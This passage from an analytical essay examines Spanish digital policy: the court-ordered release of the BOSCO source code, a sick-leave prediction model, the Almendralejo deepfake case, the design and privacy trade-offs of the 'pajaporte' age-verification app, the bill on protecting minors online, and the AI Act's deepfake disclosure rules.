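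On 11 September 2025 the court ruled for Civio and ordered the release of the source code. According to Observacom's *Spanish Supreme Court recognizes the right to access the source code*, it held that the state could not use intellectual property to prevent public scrutiny. Wisner Glusko, in *The Impact of the Bosco Case*, calls the judgment a turning point. However, the judgment does not go as far as Escrivá, who had promised openness as the normal practice. Civio had to ask for the code and then wait almost seven years.

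The case also shows how much depended on his exceptions. He mentioned "security" without defining it, and probably had policing in mind. The administration defended the secrecy of BOSCO on grounds of computer security, which could apply to almost any public program that handles personal data. If his exception covered computer security too, the rule would apply to very few of these programs.

BOSCO applies fixed criteria and does not learn from data. The algorithm that Social Security used for sick leave was closer to what Legarda had in mind. Since 2018, the National Social Security Institute had used a predictive model to estimate which workers on sick leave were probably fit to return, so that medical inspectors could review those cases first. Escrivá was the minister responsible for the institute from January 2020 to November 2023. In April 2023, the newspaper *El Confidencial* and the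 investigative group Lighthouse Reports drew attention to the model, whose workings Social Security had not made public.

A doctor still decided each case, so the model fitted Escrivá's idea of a tool that helps officials. But it influenced whom the inspectors called in, and the people on the list could not examine the reasons. Publishing the code alone would not have solved this, because an outsider looking for bias would also need to know which data the model used and how often it was wrong about different groups of workers. Withholding some details can be reasonable if people could use them to avoid inspection, but that does not justify keeping error rates secret.

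In his reply to Legarda, Escrivá said that the administration had used such tools little or not at all, and he did not mention the model. That was fair if he meant generative AI, but his former ministry had used an older form of AI throughout his time there. It would have been the obvious case for showing what "absolute transparency" required.

### What existed by 2026

The digital administration agency is the clearest institutional result. The government approved its statute in November 2024, two months after Escrivá left. The budget law for 2022 had provided for the agency before his ministry existed, but he took up the drafting and made it a priority.

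The staffing reforms advanced unevenly. Ministerial orders on workforce planning and professional managers, which were out for consultation when he spoke to the Senate, followed in April 2024. He had planned to include a substitute for the replacement rate in the 2025 budget, but Parliament passed no budget for that year and the old rule stayed in force. The amendment to end compulsory appointments, which he had promised for 2024, did not arrive that year.

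The assistant for officials reached the pilot stage under his successor. In January 2025 Sánchez announced the first two applications of the ALIA models. One would help primary care doctors detect heart failure earlier. The other was an internal chatbot meant to help Tax Agency staff serve taxpayers faster. It closely resembles the copilot Escrivá had described a year before.

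## Deepfakes and the protection of minors online

In September 2023 families in Almendralejo, a town of some 30,000 people in south-western Spain, found that boys were sharing deepfake nude pictures of local schoolgirls. The boys had taken ordinary photographs of the girls, many from social media, and used an AI app to replace the clothes with an invented naked body. More than twenty girls came forward, the youngest aged eleven. In 2024 a juvenile court in Badajoz gave fifteen minors a year's probation for creating child sexual abuse images and for offences against moral integrity, a category of Spanish criminal law that covers degrading treatment.

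### A question that got lost

Andala, of Sumar, raised the Almendralejo case with Escrivá in committee on 29 January 2024, when it was four months old. According to the Congreso de los Diputados transcript, she mentioned it as a known consequence of generative AI, then asked whether he planned any rules to protect artists' copyright and had any proposals for protecting minors. The question was one of about a dozen in her speech. Escrivá talked about data centres and chips, and otherwise referred her back to his remarks on AESIA and risky uses. He also praised the 017 cybersecurity helpline, which advises children and parents among others, but did not connect it with her question. Neither of his replies mentioned Almendralejo, minors or copyright.

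No one pressed Escrivá on the subject. Cortés, of the PP, had called unsuitable content for minors a big problem and saved it for his second turn because he thought it important, but he used that turn to discuss spending indicators, telecommunications rules and audiovisual training. Calvo Gómez, of Junts, mentioned harm to minors only as a reason to give Catalan regulators more power over platforms. The PP returned to the subject two weeks later at a parliamentary conference, four days before the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, applied in full. Its deputy secretary Noelia Núñez complained there that Spain still had work to do under the law. PP's *Núñez reclama al Gobierno que cumpla los requisitos de la Ley* (2024) also credits the party with getting the Senate to study the dangers children face online.

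Escrivá seems to have said little or nothing in public about deepfakes as digital minister. His slides for the Senate on 7 March, *Comparecencia de Líneas Generales en la Comisión de Transformación Digital* (Ministerio para la Transformación Digital y de la Función Pública, 2024), mention neither deepfakes nor minors, though two of the proposals in them would have been natural places to discuss faked images of real people. One is public support for AI models that handle text, images and sound together, trained partly on broadcasters' archives and voice recordings. The other gives AESIA the task of building a consensus on the limits of AI.

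When he did take up harm to minors online, his subject was pornography.

### How the age check was meant to work

Cañedo and Rodriguez Castro (2024), in *Spain takes important steps to protect minors on the internet*, note that a 2022 law already required video-sharing platforms to check users' ages before showing content that could harm minors, and that the data-protection agency had introduced a verification system in December 2023. Spain still lacked a tool that everyone could use.

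On 12 March 2024 the cabinet set up a working group to design an age-verification system. Escrivá's ministry chaired it, and the interior and youth ministries, the data-protection agency and the competition regulator took part. The group started from the principle that adults should prove their age anonymously, so that children would not have to provide anything that could be used to track them, according to the Ministerio para la Transformación Digital y de la Función Pública's *El Gobierno constituye el Grupo de Trabajo para diseñar el sistema* (2024).

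Escrivá presented the resulting app on 1 July. Cartera Digital Beta ("Digital Wallet Beta") could also hold documents such as university degrees. An adult would install it and log in with an electronic identity card, a digital certificate or Cl@ve, the state's online identification system. The ministry's general secretariat for digital administration would confirm the person's age and send the phone thirty credentials, valid for a month.

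The technical specification, Ministerio para la Transformación Digital y de la Función Pública's *Sistema de verificación de edad para el acceso a contenidos en línea* (2024), describes a credential that certifies that the holder is an adult without including a name or date of birth. The credential also carries a public key, a long number that the phone generates together with a matching private key. The private key never leaves the phone, as heise online's *Spain's "porn passport" to implement EU plans* notes.

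To enter an adult site, the user would scan a code on the screen. The app would check that the site was on an official list of recognised platforms, ask the user to confirm, and send one credential signed with the private key. The signature would show that the credential belonged to that phone, so a teenager could not use a copy on another one. The app also had a lock, opened by the owner's face, a pattern or a code, to stop children from using it on a parent's phone.

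The website would therefore receive proof that the visitor held an adult's credential, but not the visitor's identity. It would also receive the credential's public key. If that key never changed, sites could use it to recognise a returning visitor and to match their visitors with those of other sites, so the app needed thirty credentials rather than one. The app would assign up to three credentials to a site at a time, choose among them at random, use each no more than ten times and never show the same one to two sites. Two sites could not match their visitors by key, and a single site could link at most ten visits that way. It could still recognise people by the usual means, such as cookies or an account.

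The press mostly described the system as allowing thirty visits a month, and the app soon became known as *pajaporte*, which combines the Spanish word for "passport" with slang for masturbation. Carmen Cabanillas, the director general who chaired the working group, added to the confusion by saying that a credential would work three times on the same platform, according to Notife's *En España, los adultos que quieran entrar en webs porno deberán tener*. The specification allowed ten uses per credential, or up to 300 visits per batch, and let users request a new batch when they were running out. The limits were meant to make users harder to track, not to restrict how much pornography they could view.

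### Could the state see who was watching?

Eduardo Cruz, who founded the parental-control company Qustodio, thought the danger came from the state. He told the press that the administration would know who had asked for credentials and that this information could leak. A future government could also use the system to restrict access to information it disliked. He called the scheme a "horrible idea worthy of the worst dictatorships". Cabanillas said the system destroyed the link between a person and their keys after issuing the credentials, so the only trail was inside the phone (Notife).

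Cruz was right that the state had to identify everyone who applied. His warning that a leak could show how often people used their credentials was less convincing, because the phone stored that count and communicated directly with the website. At most, an early request for a new batch would suggest heavy use.

The ministry's answer gave users good technical protection against being followed from site to site, but they had to rely partly on trust for protection against the state. The secretariat received each public key when it issued a credential, and the website received the same key when the person used it. If the secretariat kept a list of names and keys and obtained a site's records, it could work out who had visited. The specification says the secretariat will not store that link, but the cryptography does not enforce this promise. The specification also mentions a stronger technique,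 the zero-knowledge proof, as future work. A suitable version would let people prove that they are adults without giving the site anything the issuer could recognise.

### Would it keep minors out?

In *Puertas, campos y “pajaportes”*, a newspaper column published two days after the presentation, Enrique Dans (2024) called the tool a failed attempt that would achieve "absolutely nothing". He thought the government knew this from the start and wanted to be able to say it had done something. He especially distrusted attempts to solve such problems one country at a time.

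Escrivá had conceded part of this at the presentation, where he said the problem was technically complex, the tool was not enough and there might be ways around it. He still considered the tool "the most necessary and effective measure at this time" for starting to deal with minors' access, Notife reported.

The main gap in the age-verification tool was that it would be compulsory only for adult platforms established in Spain. The ministry's slides, La Moncloa's *Sistema de verificación de la mayoría de edad* (2024), list instant messaging, websites and social networks as the ways in which minors reach pornography. Cabanillas explained that most of the large messaging services, social networks and browsers were based in Ireland, and that a service such as Telegram could use the tool if it wished. In the slides, the ministry also asked app stores and the makers of devices and operating systems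 to cooperate. INCIBE, the national cybersecurity institute, would keep a list of foreign adult sites so that browsers could check a user's age before opening them.

Escrivá said he expected "maximum collaboration" from the platforms, although they had no obligation to cooperate. "We are acting in advance," he said, and he asked them to do the same, according to heise online. He was referring to the EU's new digital identity rules, under which platforms must accept European identity wallets by October 2027 at the latest. Very large platforms must accept a wallet if they already ask users to identify themselves and the user chooses to use one. The rules do not require platforms to check ages, so a site that lets everyone in without asking can continue to do so unless another law forbids it.

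The government was preparing a stronger measure, a change to telecommunications law that would let the competition regulator block pornographic sites lacking an effective age check. The government was already talking to internet providers about how to block sites. Blocking would apply to foreign sites, although an older teenager could often get around it with a VPN, which makes the user appear to be in another country.

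Dans went too far in saying that the tool would achieve nothing. An age check that a determined sixteen-year-old can get around may still stop a nine-year-old who arrives by accident, and Escrivá was mainly worried about first contact with pornography, which he said happened between the ages of nine and eleven. However, no trial supported his claim that the measure was effective. The evidence he gave was about the harm. Seven in ten adolescents regularly watched pornography, and sexual assaults by minors had risen by 116 per cent in five years, according to the Ministerio para la Transformación Digital y de la Función Pública's *Cartera Digital Beta, la aplicación que incluye el sistema de verificación* (2024). The rise in assaults does not show that pornography caused them, and neither figure shows whether an age check would help. This evidence fell short of the control groups he had called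 for in January.

He promised that the app would be available to all citizens by the end of that summer, but more than a year later it was still part of a pilot, by then a European one. In May 2025 Spain's wallet became one of the technologies for testing a common EU age-check app that each country could adapt, as Biometric Update's *Spain’s digital wallet to be included in EU age assurance app pilot* reported. In June, Spain, France and Greece presented the wallet to other governments as robust and respectful of privacy. Cyprus, Slovenia and Denmark signed their joint proposal, and six more countries supported it in the debate, according to the Ministerio para la Transformación Digital y de la Función Pública (2025).

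This partly answered Dans, since a common European system avoids some of the problems of a national one. In November 2025 López still described the age check as something Europe would introduce thanks to the pilot (Ministerio para la Transformación Digital y de la Función Pública, 2025). He was speaking at the launch of a study of children's digital lives based on more than 100,000 responses from pupils, teachers and parents. Member states have until the end of 2026 to offer their citizens a full identity wallet, which should eventually replace the Spanish beta.

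### The bill on minors

Escrivá called the age check part of a "more than necessary" national agreement to protect children online. Unlike his proposed agreement on AI, this one had a legal text, the draft organic law on protecting minors in digital environments. The cabinet first approved the draft in June 2024. It would require manufacturers to include parental controls in phones and tablets, and platforms to verify age effectively. His ministry was responsible for the technical side of this work.

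The Ministry of Justice was responsible for the part that dealt with cases like Almendralejo. After the cabinet approved the bill for Parliament on 25 March 2025, the justice minister, Félix Bolaños, explained that it would make sexual or seriously degrading deepfakes an offence against moral integrity, as ensegundos.do's *España castigará los videos sexuales falsos elaborados con IA* (2025) reported. The Ministry of Youth and Children oversaw a committee of experts on safe digital environments, whose chair presented its work to the Congreso de los Diputados in December 2024.

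This division of labour helps explain why Escrivá talked about age checks and not deepfakes. It does not fully explain his silence in January, because Andala had asked about generative AI, which was his responsibility, and he could at least have told her which ministry was working on the criminal law.

The new offence would probably matter most to adult victims. The court in Badajoz could punish the Almendralejo boys under existing law because Spain's ban on child sexual abuse images already covers realistic fakes. No specific offence protects a woman whose colleague makes the same kind of picture of her, so prosecutors have to rely on offences written for other purposes.

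By October 2025 the bill had reached the Justice Committee of the Congreso de los Diputados, which heard from experts on the 22nd and 23rd. It is unclear whether deputies have since voted on the final text. Like the AI governance bill, the bill needs an absolute majority.

### The duty to label deepfakes

The AI Act instead relies on telling people when content is artificial. Under Article 50, companies that provide generative AI must mark its output so that software can recognise it as artificial. Anyone who uses an AI system professionally to make a deepfake must also disclose that the content is artificial or altered. For a work that is evidently artistic, satirical or fictional, a notice that does not spoil the work is enough.

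The duty to disclose would not have applied to the boys in Almendralejo, because the Act exempts people who use AI for purely personal purposes. A label would not have helped the girls much either, because a picture can humiliate the girl in it even if everyone at school knows it is fake. Disclosure is more useful when the harm depends on deceiving the viewer, as with a fake speech by a politician, although the people most intent on deceiving are the least likely to comply.

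The Act set 2 August 2026 as the starting date for these duties. The Commission proposed allowing extra time to mark the output of generative systems already on the market, but not to disclose deepfakes, so the duty to disclose has very probably applied since August. The Act allows fines of up to €15 million or 3 per cent of a company's worldwide turnover for breaches. The authority to impose them in Spain depends on the AI governance bill.
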